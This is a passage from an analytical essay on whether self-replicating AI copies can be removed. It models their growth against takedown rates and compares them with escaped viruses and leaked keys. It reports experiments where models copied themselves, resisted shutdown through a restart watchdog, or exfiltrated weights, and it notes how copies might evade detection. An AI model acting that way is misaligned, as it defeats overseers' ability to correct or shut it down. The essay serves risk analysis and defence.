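The objection is strongest against reading the success rates as forecasts. A 33% success rate against a server chosen for its weakness can't be used to estimate the rate against a bank, or even against a server picked at random. The objection is a weaker reason to dismiss the experiments as irrelevant, because many real machines are badly protected. Guan and colleagues took the flaws in their test machines from official and industry lists of problems that attackers exploit or that are common in practice. Each machine was therefore fairly realistic on its own, but it was unrealistic for every machine to have such a flaw. The experiments give some idea of what happens after a system finds a weak machine, but not of how long it would take to find one.

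The gap between test conditions and real ones may be smaller for household devices. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the danger as worms spreading across poorly secured devices, and people rarely run intrusion detection on a television box. The owner might notice films stuttering but would probably blame the box. An internet provider would be more likely to notice the copying, because even a compressed model takes up several gigabytes and a television box normally doesn't send that much data.

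Critics also often object that the researchers told the systems to spread. This is true of all the main trials, which measured whether systems can copy themselves, not whether they tend to do so uninstructed. The evidence on that tendency is thinner and harder to interpret. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, even as the measured ability rose. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Air and colleagues, found that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a group of servers and put under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled evaluation, the model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

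In a laboratory test, Pan and colleagues placed a file in the system's container with a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old version. They asked the system to keep itself in operation and preserve its running processes during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. They call this self-copying without explicit instructions, and the request did not mention copying. But copying was a fairly natural way for a system facing a shutdown to follow a request to stay in operation, so the example is better evidence of the risk of careless instructions than of a drive to survive.

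The objection that researchers told the systems to spread matters little if the worry is about criminals, who would do the same. People who fear that systems will copy themselves unprompted also need evidence that systems tend to do so, which these experiments mostly don't provide.

Some of the simplifications may have made the systems look weaker than they are. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune their harnesses to it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their prototype no way to hide, and it used a fairly small model that was about a year old. They argue that the harness limited earlier systems more than the model did. If so, tests with simple harnesses underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. But Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4 on the same test, which suggests that the model also matters a great deal.

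### Surviving removal

The argument that self-copying is irreversible depends on copies surviving when people try to remove them, but no one tried to remove them during the main trials. Pan and colleagues wiped the containers after each trial. Air and colleagues stopped their chain after the third copy, which was still working and could have attacked another server. Guan and colleagues ran their prototype for a week on a network with no defenders.

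The closest thing to a test of removal is a single run in the Fudan study. The researchers told a system based on Qwen2.5-72B to find its own program and prevent anyone from killing it. The system set up a background process to monitor the program, which restarted it immediately when the researchers stopped it by hand. This is a standard way to keep server software running. It would defeat someone who only closed the program, but not someone who disconnected the machine or erased the disk.

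Guan and colleagues make the much stronger claim that disabling any subset of the machines their prototype has taken over would not neutralise it, because surviving copies would share out the work and could retake machines that people had cleaned. They designed it to behave this way, and sharing work among processors is a sensible precaution against losing some of them. But the claim cannot be true of every subset, because copies on machines without a graphics processor depend on a model running elsewhere. If defenders on a network like this one disconnected the five machines able to run the model, along with the attacker's own server, the other copies would have nowhere to send their queries unless they could find a new processor or a commercial service to use.

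The television boxes have a similar weakness. Each of the 15 boxes held only two of the model's layers, the successive steps in its computation. Unless another box had a duplicate of those layers, removing one would stop the model until something replaced it. 华尔街见闻 writes that unplugging any one box would make no difference to the network, though that may be true of a population of millions. A population built this way could be very hard to find in full, even if each running copy were easy to break.

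The prototype did not conceal itself, so it is also a poor guide to how hard real copies would be to find. It left the same traces on each machine, which monitoring software could look for. Guan and colleagues warn that a future attacker could use the model's reasoning to hide, for example by cleaning up records or imitating normal traffic. They did not test this, because publishing a stealthy worm would be dangerous. As a result, nobody has published a measurement of how well such copies hide or how quickly a competent team would find them.

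RepliBench covers persistence as one of its four areas, so it can help show whether a model knows how to keep a program running. But its separate tasks cannot show how long a population of copies would last against opponents who change their methods. AISI's post introducing the benchmark is accordingly cautious about permanence. It describes harms ranging from nuisances such as a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks, but says only that the risks "may be especially difficult to reverse".

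A better test would put copies on an isolated network and have a team of defenders find and remove them without being told where they were. The researchers would record how long the team took to remove the last copy, how many users it had to disconnect, and whether any copies returned. They could repeat the test with copies that try to hide and defenders who have their own AI systems. The test would be expensive, but most of the equipment already exists, and Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network.

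Even that test would leave out the condition that worries people most, which is that nobody runs every server on the open internet. Because Guan and colleagues ran every server in their experiment, they could place the controls that confined their prototype underneath the virtual machines, where it had no access, and the controls held throughout. They chose this placement because they found that the prototype sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure.

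## Growth against removal: when a population of copies dies out

The experiments measured how well AI systems multiply when nobody removes the copies. A population's survival also depends on how quickly copies disappear. Epidemiologists compare the same two rates for infectious diseases. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM used epidemiologists' methods to study computer viruses, which then spread largely on floppy disks. Later researchers adapted the models to internet worms.

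### The basic model

Suppose each running copy creates an average of b new running copies a day and disappears at an average rate of m a day. With b = 0.3, ten copies would make about three more in a day. Both takedowns and decay contribute to m. New copies count only if they work. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which presents a model of this kind for AI systems, counts a new system only once it can help add others, so a break-in that leaves no working agent behind adds nothing.

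The net growth rate is b − m, so the expected number of copies after t days, starting from N, is N × e^((b − m)t). A copy survives for 1/m days on average and makes b copies a day, so the reproduction number R, the average number of new running copies that one running copy creates before it disappears, is b/m. A population tends to grow if R is above 1 and to shrink towards zero if R is below 1. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, call the dividing line at R = 1 the epidemic threshold, and it appeared in all of the IBM group's models.

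Suppose a population of copies doubles every three days, consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that doubling would take days. It multiplies by about 1.26 each day. If defenders removed 21% of the copies every day, on top of any losses already occurring, the population would stay level, because 1.26 × 0.79 is about 1. If they removed more, it would shrink. If they instead removed 99% of the copies once and then stopped, the survivors would restore the population in about 20 days.

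### Why the early number of copies matters

The growth formula gives an average, and a small population can depart a long way from it. A single copy may disappear before it has made another, even if R is well above 1. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually die out. The first thing that happens to the copy is either that it disappears, with probability m/(b + m), or that it makes another copy, with probability b/(b + m). If it makes another, both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

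q = m/(b + m) + q² × b/(b + m)

The extinction probability is the smaller of the two solutions, q = 1 and q = m/b, so extinction is certain if m is at least as large as b. If b is larger, one copy's line dies out with probability m/b, and the lines of n independent copies all die out with probability (m/b)ⁿ.

Suppose that b is 0.3 and m is 0.2, so that R is 1.5 and the population doubles about once a week. A population that starts with one copy would still die out with probability 0.67, but one that starts with ten would do so with probability only 0.017. An escape that begins with one copy will probably fail even if nobody notices it, but if defenders first learn of an escape when ten copies are running, they can't expect the copies to die out by chance. *A unified prediction of computer virus spread in connected networks* draws a similar distinction between the long-run outcome, which depends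 on which side of a boundary the virus is on, and the short-run chance of extinction, which depends on how the outbreak starts.

The formula assumes that all copies are equally good at spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) suggests that this may be wrong. The study followed an attack that passes between AI agents and infected 318 of them over 12 runs. Of these, 53% never infected another agent, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions with an identifiable source. Such unevenness makes early extinction more likely, because a new copy will usually spread little or not at all. If R is still 1.5 but fewer copies do most of the spreading (a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion of 0.5), the chance that ten copies die out rises from about 2% to 7%. The lines that survive tend to include a prolific spreader, so they grow faster at first.

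Defenders gain little time by tolerating a larger outbreak. If the population doubles every three days, letting it grow tenfold gives them only ten more days. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) makes this point about agents that need approval to start further agents. In its simulations, when each agent started three others on average, the population reached 100,000 in a median of 11 generations. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi used the same kind of mathematics to design an automatic defence that stops a worm in its early stages, before people would have time to respond.

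A large outbreak is still reversible if defenders can raise m far enough. Suppose 10,000 copies are running when m rises from 0.2 to 0.45, while b stays at 0.3. R falls to 0.67, and the expected number of copies falls to one in about 61 days. The chance that none are left by then is about 72%, and it reaches 99% around day 85. A government that wanted to be nearly sure that no copies were left would have to keep up the effort for several weeks after the problem seemed to be over.

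Crawley and Tanaka question another simplification, that b is the same however many copies there are. AI agents can divide up a task and share what they find, so a large group may break into machines that a small group could not. In their model, this means that populations below a critical size shrink and those above it grow, even though each agent is equally capable in both. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who with a colleague found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that they would die out, but a group of more than about 463 would grow.

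If copies do depend on one another in this way, recall becomes easier in one respect, because defenders would only have to push the population below the critical size and let it decline, rather than find every last copy. But a large group that escaped together could grow even if every small trial had died out. Crawley and Tanaka offer a toy model and do not claim that any current system is near such a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published tests of groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks used at most 16.

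### A limited number of hosts

Exponential growth ends when suitable hosts become scarce. Models usually account for this by multiplying b by the share of hosts still free. With K hosts in total, the number of copies then levels off at K × (1 − m/b), where new copies just replace those that disappear. If b is 0.3 and m is 0.2, this is a third of the hosts. Raising m to 0.25 would halve the population, to a sixth of the hosts, but would not eliminate it.

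A ceiling therefore limits a population's size but doesn't make it die out. Strictly speaking, chance will eventually wipe out any population with a ceiling, but with 1,000 hosts and an R of 1.5 the expected wait is far longer than the age of the universe. Critics of the irreversibility argument who point out that hosts are finite are right about the scale of the problem, but they also need to show that the removal rate m can exceed the copying rate b.

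*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the same formula to an attack that spreads among OpenClaw agents. It assumes that there are 40,000 active agents, that each is in contact with five others per cycle, and that people clear 5% of infections per cycle. For agents that use MiniMax-M2.5, a model on which 84% of attempts succeeded, the formula gives a ceiling of about 97% of agents infected, which the infection approaches within seven or eight cycles. The success rate comes from experiments, but the 5% is an assumption meant to represent occasional human oversight. Owners would presumably clear infections faster if they learned that nearly every agent had been hijacked.

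Code Red was a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted a curve of this type to the number of probes that one organisation's network received each hour. At the start, each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour, and growth slowed as vulnerable servers ran out. To stop the early growth by cleaning servers, people would have had to clean each one within 33 minutes of infection, on average. If a population of copies doubled every three days, they would have a little over four days on average to remove each copy.

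The curve matched the early outbreak well, although Staniford and colleagues had left removal out of the model and assumed that an infected server stays infected. It fit less well later in the day, because probes fell during the last five hours before the worm's programmed stop at midnight, which a model without removal cannot explain. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, found that people were cleaning infected servers and protecting uninfected ones, and that the worm's own traffic was slowing its spread by overloading some of the internet's routers. More than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped sending probes before midnight.

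The two models give quite different estimates of the worm's spread on the same day. Staniford and colleagues concluded that by early evening it had infected almost every vulnerable server that was online. Zou and colleagues put the share at about 60%. They warn that extrapolating from a worm's early growth, without allowing for the response, will always overestimate how far it spreads. The warning applies to AI copies as well, since people would start looking for them during an outbreak. Defenders can also change both sides of the threshold at once, because protecting a machine lowers b and cleaning one raises m.

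In some networks, copies run short of new hosts they can reach long before they have spread to the whole network. White and colleagues found that early computer viruses spread much more slowly than exponentially because users exchanged disks mostly with the same few people, whose machines were soon infected. An AI system that can reach any address on the internet would not have this limitation, but one confined to an office network might.

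### Reseeding and stopping too early

Code Red's author had programmed the worm to stop spreading at the end of 19 July and start again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues report that infected machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it in between. When the other machines' clocks reached August, it broke out again. By then owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers, and the worm spread much more slowly, at about 0.7 new infections per hour for each infected server. But it returned every month after that, stronger each time, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

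Reseeding from a stored copy can restart an outbreak in much the same way, and the work this leaves for defenders again depends on R. If b is 0.3 and m is 0.45, each restart produces only three running copies on average, including the first, before the line dies out. With one restart a day, about seven copies would be running at any time. With one every hundred days, there would usually be none. But if m falls back to 0.2, each restart has a one in three chance of growing into a large outbreak, and five restarts have an 87% chance of producing at least one.

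A stored file that someone may restart does not make a running population permanent, but defenders must keep m above b for as long as the file and people willing to run it exist. Health agencies do something similar when they contain imported cases of a disease they have eliminated at home. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) examines a related case in which a permitted source stays active and keeps producing descendants that could not sustain themselves. Testing whether the descendants' R is below 1 would not reveal the problem, because the source keeps adding new ones.

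Defenders can also undo their own work by relaxing before the last copy is gone. In the weeks before 6 March 1992, alarming news reports led many people to check their computers for Michelangelo, a virus designed to overwrite parts of the hard disk on that date. White and colleagues report that these checks turned up far more cases of other viruses than of Michelangelo, with about three times as many of Stoned, the most common. The number of incidents dropped for a few months and then rose again. The checks had raised m briefly without changing the conditions that let viruses spread.

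The same thing would happen to an outbreak of 10,000 AI copies if defenders held m at 0.45 for 30 days and then let it fall to 0.2. About 110 copies would remain, and the population would return to 10,000 in another 45 days. It might be hard to persuade companies and taxpayers to keep paying for removal once 99% of the copies were gone, even though the effort matters most at that stage.

### Adaptation

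So far we have assumed that all copies are equally easy to remove. In practice, some would be on machines that nobody checks, or would behave in ways that defenders' tools don't recognise. A removal campaign eliminates the easy ones first, so the harder ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

Suppose that 10 copies out of 10,000 escape the improved removal effort and still disappear at a rate of only 0.2 a day, while the others disappear at 0.45. The total falls for 29 days, to about 310, and defenders could reasonably think they were winning. But by then most of the surviving copies are evasive, and the population passes 10,000 again about 40 days later. Defenders who watched only the total would notice the problem late. Tracking how long individual copies last would help them notice it sooner, since a rising average would show that the remaining copies were harder to remove.

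Evasive copies can also arise after removal has begun. A population of 10,000 that is shrinking at the rates in the example would still make about 20,000 further copies before it died out. If one in 10,000 of those were evasive, the chance of an evasive line establishing itself would be nearly one half. For a population of 100, it would be less than 1%. Early removal therefore has a second benefit, because it leaves the copies fewer opportunities to change.

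AI systems do not mutate by accident as viruses do, because computers normally copy files exactly. The variation would have to come from agents that rewrite their harness, pass on notes or train their weights further. Such changes could be much more useful to them than random ones. *Evolutionary AI Control* addresses this possibility in a separate requirement for containment, because inherited changes can turn a line with an R below 1 into one with an R above 1. Programmers have deliberately changed worms with the same effect. The first version of Code Red spread poorly because a programming error made all its copies try the same addresses. Six days later someone released a corrected version, otherwise almost identical, that infected hundreds of thousands of servers within a day.

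Adaptation also affects which epidemic model fits. Zou and colleagues criticise the IBM models for assuming that a cleaned computer can catch the same virus again immediately, since people who clean a machine often fix the flaw that let the worm in. But an agent that can look for a different flaw, as Guan and colleagues' prototype could, might retake the machine, which would make the IBM assumption more accurate. Patching would still help, because each fix removes one way in, and a machine with no usable flaws is no longer a potential host.

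Defenders can adapt too, because once investigators work out how one copy hides, they can search for others that use the same method. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), also from the IBM research, describes a simple version called a kill signal, in which people who find one infected machine check its neighbours. Kill signals may explain why so few machines in well-protected businesses had viruses. They would work especially well against AI copies that kept records of where they had sent their descendants, though an agent that expected a search might delete its records.

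### What the models can predict

Researchers have been better at explaining worm outbreaks than at forecasting them. Zou and colleagues ran their Code Red simulation 100 times, and the results never differed by more than 0.23% of the population. Chance has little effect once an outbreak is large, so a forecast could be very accurate if the rates were known. But they chose their rates to match an outbreak that had already happened, and they say nobody yet had a way to work out the rates beforehand. For AI copies, the experiments give rough estimates of b under favourable conditions and no estimates of m.

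The rates also change with the machines people use. White and colleagues at IBM followed several hundred thousand PCs for six years and saw fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses in real incidents, partly because many viruses were below the epidemic threshold. Those that did spread took months or years to become common. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, could spread only from computers started from floppy disks, and it nearly vanished once most PCs had hard disks. The researchers concluded that changes like this had affected the number of viruses worldwide more than antivirus software had. They also wrote that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records". Six years after that, when far more computers were on the internet, Code Red took less than a day to become common.

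Whether the spread of an AI system is irreversible therefore depends on removal as well as copying. A system that can copy itself perfectly will still die out if its copies disappear faster than they multiply, and one that copies itself poorly can persist if nobody removes it. Anyone who calls a spread irreversible is predicting that copies will keep multiplying faster than they disappear (b > m) whatever people do, and that enough copies will exist early on to survive bad luck. This could be true of a small model on television boxes that nobody checks, but false of a large model on rented processors that somebody has to pay for every month.

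## The comparison with escaped pathogens and leaked data

AI copies in some ways resemble escaped viruses and leaked files, the most familiar examples of things that people cannot recall once they have spread. Viruses support the irreversibility argument less than they seem to, because health agencies have stopped several escapes of a deadly virus. The comparison with leaked files works well for stored copies of an AI but poorly for running ones.

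### Influenza in 1977 and SARS afterwards

H1N1 influenza disappeared from the human population in 1957, when another subtype of the virus replaced it. In May 1977 researchers isolated it at almost the same time in three parts of northeast China, and it then spread worldwide. It mainly affected people aged 26 or younger, who had never been exposed to it. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total, fell ill within nine days. The disease was mild, killing fewer than 5 people in 100,000, slightly fewer than seasonal influenza kills.

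The H1N1 influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 had hardly changed in a quarter of a century. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) compared its main surface protein with those of viruses collected between 1948 and 1951 and found only four differences among 566 amino acids. Influenza viruses normally change as they spread, so this one had almost certainly been kept in a freezer during the intervening years.

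Researchers still disagree about how the 1977 H1N1 virus got out. The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is the most likely source. Soviet scientists had tested live influenza vaccines on almost 40,000 children, and many of the 1977 samples could not grow at higher temperatures, a typical trait of viruses weakened for vaccines. A leading Chinese virologist also told a colleague that a trial had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) calls it an accidental release during laboratory activities, but also finds an insufficiently weakened vaccine strain plausible. *The Growing Phenomenon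 of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* leaves both possibilities open and reports that the virus had probably been spreading for about a year before anyone detected it.

The dispute matters much more for laboratory safety rules than for the question of recall. On either account, people reintroduced the virus from a stored sample, and its descendants circulated for 32 years. They died out in 2009 only because a new H1N1 virus from pigs displaced them, according to *Antigenic and structural analysis of the influenza hemagglutinin lateral patch*. The 1977 virus is an example of an escape that nobody recalled, but it is weaker evidence that recall was impossible, because governments had little reason to try drastic measures against a mild disease.

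SARS, a severe lung disease, infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries and killed 774, so there was every reason to act against it. In July 2003 WHO announced that the chain of human transmission was broken. But laboratories had kept samples of the virus, and by the following April it had infected six people working in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Seven others caught it from one of them, according to *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS*.

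Dhawan and colleagues describe what happened each time. In Singapore, a student working with West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. The student exposed 84 people, 25 of whom quarantined at home, and none of the 84 fell ill. In Taiwan, a military scientist cleaned up a spill badly and then flew to a conference, so officials had to quarantine at least 74 contacts. In the Beijing outbreak, the worst of the three, a student infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined 747 people at the institute where the student worked, and the outbreak ended after three generations of infection.

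Air and colleagues warn that an agent that spreads by itself cannot be contained at a single point, because "every copy must be disabled". The same was true of SARS, but health agencies still broke every chain of infection, first in a large epidemic and then after each escape, without destroying every stored sample. SARS is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a surviving stored copy makes a running population permanent, although each later outbreak began with one or two people in a place where health workers already knew what to look for.

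### Copying before detection

SARS was easier to stop than influenza partly because patients usually felt ill before they became very infectious. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, modelled when isolating people with symptoms is enough to end an outbreak. The result depends on the reproduction number R and on θ, the share of transmission from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any.

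Suppose health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear. Each patient then infects only R × θ others on average, and the outbreak shrinks if this is below 1. So the condition for control is:

θ < 1/R

If isolation works for only a fraction ε of patients, each one infects R × (1 − ε + εθ) others on average, and this has to be below 1 instead.

Fraser and colleagues estimated that each SARS patient would infect 2 to 4 others without controls (R), and that less than 11% of transmission happened before symptoms (θ). Even at the top of both ranges, a patient would infect only 0.44 people before showing symptoms, so prompt isolation could end the outbreak. Isolating 90% of patients would be enough, but if only 75% were isolated, each patient would still infect about 1.3 others on average. Containing SARS therefore required very thorough isolation as well as a virus that spread little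 before symptoms appeared.

Fraser and colleagues estimated that 30% to 50% of pandemic influenza transmission comes from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them. For R, the average number of people each case infects when there are no control measures, they could set only an upper limit of 21, based on a 1978 outbreak at a boys' boarding school of the H1N1 virus that had reappeared in 1977. Isolating people with symptoms would be enough on its own only if R were below about 3.3 with 30% of transmission occurring without symptoms, or below 2 with 50%. Fraser and colleagues predicted that influenza would be very difficult to control even if health workers also traced and quarantined 90% of contacts. A government that had tried to eliminate the 1977 virus would probably have failed.

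Thompson, Bansal and colleagues also say in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that COVID-19 is still circulating, unlike SARS, because people without symptoms pass on a substantial share of infections.

For AI copies, the equivalent of θ is the share of copying that happens before defenders detect a copy and disconnect its host. This includes copying between detection and disconnection, just as Fraser and colleagues include infections that occur while a patient with symptoms is waiting for isolation. In the earlier example, b is 0.3 and m, before any detection, is 0.2, so R is 1.5 and defenders would have to keep θ below two-thirds. If they could find every copy, they could do this by disconnecting each one within about five and a half days of its start. If they could find only half, they would have to disconnect those within two days. If they could find fewer than a third, even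 immediate disconnection would not be enough.

Nobody has measured what share of copying by escaped AIs happens before detection. If they spread as fast as Palisade's copies did and defenders took the usual ten days to notice, nearly all copying would happen before detection. The closest comparison would then be HIV. Fraser and colleagues put the equivalent share for HIV, θ, above 80% and concluded that early isolation and contact tracing would have achieved little. This comparison is probably too pessimistic for large models, because sending a huge file may itself alert defenders, but it may hold for small models on household devices, where a copy could go unnoticed for as long as it runs.

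A self-copying AI may also give less warning than SARS did. SARS patients shed the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, so doctors had some warning before the most dangerous period. A copy that carries its own weights may be most noticeable while it is sending them to another machine, when the next copy is already on its way. But the network records from that transfer can show where the weights went, and defenders who act quickly can disconnect the new host before it copies the weights to another.

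Tracing copies through network records is the equivalent of contact tracing, which Fraser and colleagues found could cut transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective. Thompson and colleagues note that tracing backwards, from a case to its source, can also uncover people or places responsible for many infections. Backward tracing could be just as useful against AI copies if a few of them did most of the spreading, as in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments. But tracing works badly when each case infects the next quickly. If copies needed only an hour to reproduce, people reading network records by hand would always be behind, and defenders would have to automate the work.

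Defenders can also look for copies that cause no visible trouble. During the COVID-19 pandemic, widespread testing found many infected people without symptoms, and a company can scan all its computers, including those that seem to be working normally. However, a scan finds only what it is designed to recognise, and it misses copies on machines whose owners never run one.

Epidemiologists sometimes accept less than elimination. Thompson and colleagues list three things a government might mean when it calls an outbreak controllable: no transmission within an area, an R below 1, or severe cases below some acceptable level. Britain aimed for an R below 1 for mpox in 2022 and 2023 because it thought local elimination was impossible in the time available. By the most lenient standard, COVID-19 may now be under control in places where vaccines have made severe illness less likely, even though the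 virus cannot be recalled. Suppression could be a reasonable aim for AI copies too, if most of them did little harm.

### Leaked keys and code

Leaked files are much harder to eliminate than SARS. In February 2007, a hacker published a 16-byte key for AACS, a copy-protection system used on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. With suitable software, the key could unlock most films then on sale in those formats. It stayed on a few websites for about two months without attracting much notice, until lawyers for the companies behind AACS began demanding that sites remove it.

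The demands made the key famous. The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007) describes how Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, followed its lawyers' advice and deleted posts about the key. According to Freedom to Tinker, users then reposted it faster than Digg's administrators could remove it. The company had given in by nine that evening. A musician sang the key in a video that people played more than 45,000 times, and EDUCAUSE Review's *Naughty Bit* later counted well over 1.5 million instances on Google. Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) had correctly predicted that the key would "inevitably remain available". A programmer also put a copy into the source code of the Linux operating system, where it stayed for more than 17 years until someone removed it in a routine clean-up.

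In an earlier case, the film industry won in court but gained little. In 1999, hackers posted DeCSS, a program that broke the protection on ordinary DVDs. After the industry sued, the program disappeared from the site that had published it, but it reappeared on T-shirts and in haiku.

A more recent leak shows how AI can make removal harder. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a harness that programmers use with its models. The leak contained 512,000 lines of code, according to Jenkins (2026) in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, but no model weights. People quickly copied the code to GitHub. Anthropic's copyright complaint initially removed about 8,100 repositories, but the company later narrowed it to one repository and 96 copies of it, as APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude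 Code Leak* reports. Meanwhile, a programmer used AI tools to rewrite the software in other programming languages, hoping to keep it available without breaching copyright, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). HKU's *Claude's code* (2026) reports that the rewritten version became the fastest-downloaded repository in GitHub's history.

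These cases are famous because removal failed so badly. If a company quietly persuades three websites to delete a file and nobody else has a copy, there is no story to report, so we cannot use famous leaks to estimate how often removal works. They do show that removal tends to fail once many people want the file, as it also did with LLaMA.

A leaked file can survive and still lose much of its value. The designers of AACS expected leaks and built the system so that they could replace compromised keys. The Los Angeles Times (2007) explained that new discs would not work with the compromised versions of the playing software, which the manufacturers had already replaced. The old key still opened old discs but not new ones. However, hackers reported finding the replacement key a week before the first discs that used it went on sale. Security updates can likewise make an old self-copying program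 less effective, but an AI agent might find its own way around them, whereas hackers had to find the replacement for the AACS key.

In most respects, the AACS key is like a stored copy of a model, which needs no upkeep and does nothing by itself. People made all the duplicates, many out of annoyance at the lawyers, and when they lost interest, the copying slowed but the duplicates remained. Running copies of an AI system could keep multiplying without anyone's interest, but they would stop running if their machines stopped. The key's long survival is therefore weak evidence of how long a running copy would last.

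Size also affects how easily a file spreads. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model in Palisade's experiment is more than seven billion times as large as the key, which was short enough to print on a T-shirt. People could still share the model through torrents, but each person would need a large disk and time to download it. The text files of a personality self-replicator would be almost as easy to share as the key was.

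### How AI copies differ from both

A running copy has some features of a virus and some of a leaked file, but in several respects it is unlike either.

| Feature | Escaped virus | Leaked file | Running AI copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | The infected person's cells supply the materials | Almost nothing | Time, a file transfer and a machine to run on |
| Upkeep | A regular supply of new hosts | None | Electricity, a working machine and sometimes rent |
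| Visibility | Symptoms, which may come too late | Public posts are easy to find, private copies are not | Traffic, processor use and account records, unless the copy hides them |
| Variation | Random mutations, some of which help it spread | None, unless people alter the file | Deliberate changes to the harness, notes or weights |
| Need for hosts | People or animals without immunity | Any storage device | Machines able to run the model, or to reach one that can |
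| Who can remove it | The immune system, with help from doctors and health agencies | Whoever holds the file | The machine's owner, and sometimes a hosting company or the police |

AI copies can be harder to remove than the comparison with viruses suggests. Most people who catch influenza recover, and Fraser and colleagues put the infectious period at three to four days. The virus has to reach someone new in that time, so a population can get rid of it by preventing transmission for long enough. Computers have no comparable immune system, so a copy that defenders contain but leave on its machine may still be there months later, able to spread when they relax their controls. Quarantine alone can end many disease outbreaks, but defenders also have to erase or shut down the AI copies they isolate.

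Viruses also cannot plan ways around control measures, such as the fever checks on travellers during the SARS outbreak. A capable AI agent could learn that defenders were looking for large transfers and send its weights slowly. It might also wait for months before doing anything suspicious. Fraser and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the first few hundred cases of a new disease, but a similar early estimate for AI copies could mislead defenders if the copies changed their behaviour after the first takedowns. Pathogens also change during an outbreak, but those changes arise by chance. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the Alpha variant of COVID-19, which led to a surge of cases in Britain and strict new restrictions.

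Unlike a virus, an AI population could grow by recruiting systems that other people are already running. Crawley and Tanaka count any AI system that starts taking part as a new member, even if it is not a copy. Removing every copy of one model would not stop such a group if the recruits were different models. Cooperation can also create a critical size, which might help defenders, and biologists have considered using similar thresholds to contain gene-edited organisms.

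In other ways, both comparisons make AI copies look harder to remove than they are. A hijacked computer is more like an infected farm animal than an infected person, because its owner can erase its disk and reinstall everything, and often has a backup. Officials can likewise kill livestock to stop an outbreak, which they could not do with human patients. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged pipe at a research site in Pirbright, England, and infected animals at eight premises. Dhawan and colleagues report an R of about 15, far above the estimates for SARS, yet officials ended the outbreak by killing 1,578 animals and restricting livestock movement, although they once lifted the restrictions too early, which allowed a second cluster of cases.

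Shutting down a server removes any copies running on it, even if the AI system can replicate reliably. Shutting servers down quickly enough would reduce the number of copies, just as isolating patients reduced the number of SARS cases. Grey and Segerie therefore overstate the problem when they write that monitoring a system's use and shutting down servers become ineffective once it can replicate reliably. Monitoring by the developer, however, would miss copies that run on their own weights.

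Running copies also leave account and network records that a file on a disk does not. Crawley and Tanaka's basic model assumes that the chance of losing an agent does not depend on population size, but they note that larger populations may be easier to detect. If so, growth would make running copies more vulnerable, whereas each extra duplicate makes a leaked file harder to eliminate.

Even stored copies can be recalled if someone knows who has them. In 2005 a supplier accidentally sent samples of H2N2, an influenza virus that had not circulated since 1968, to laboratories in 18 countries as part of a routine quality test. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* records that WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the laboratories to destroy them. The laboratories were known and had good reasons to cooperate. Nobody has a list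 of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, but far fewer people have the hardware to run a large one.

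## Finite hosting: the machines and money a copy needs

Copies can run only on a limited number of machines, but how much this helps with recall depends on the model's size. A small open model can run on a gaming computer, and renting the hardware costs about $5 a day. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs a server that rents for about $2,000 a day, and a few companies own most of these servers.

### What a running copy uses

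To host a copy, a machine needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, plus some extra for the text the model is working on. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with 24. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes and needs a data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80, unless somebody compresses the model first. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would nearly fill 20 H100s.

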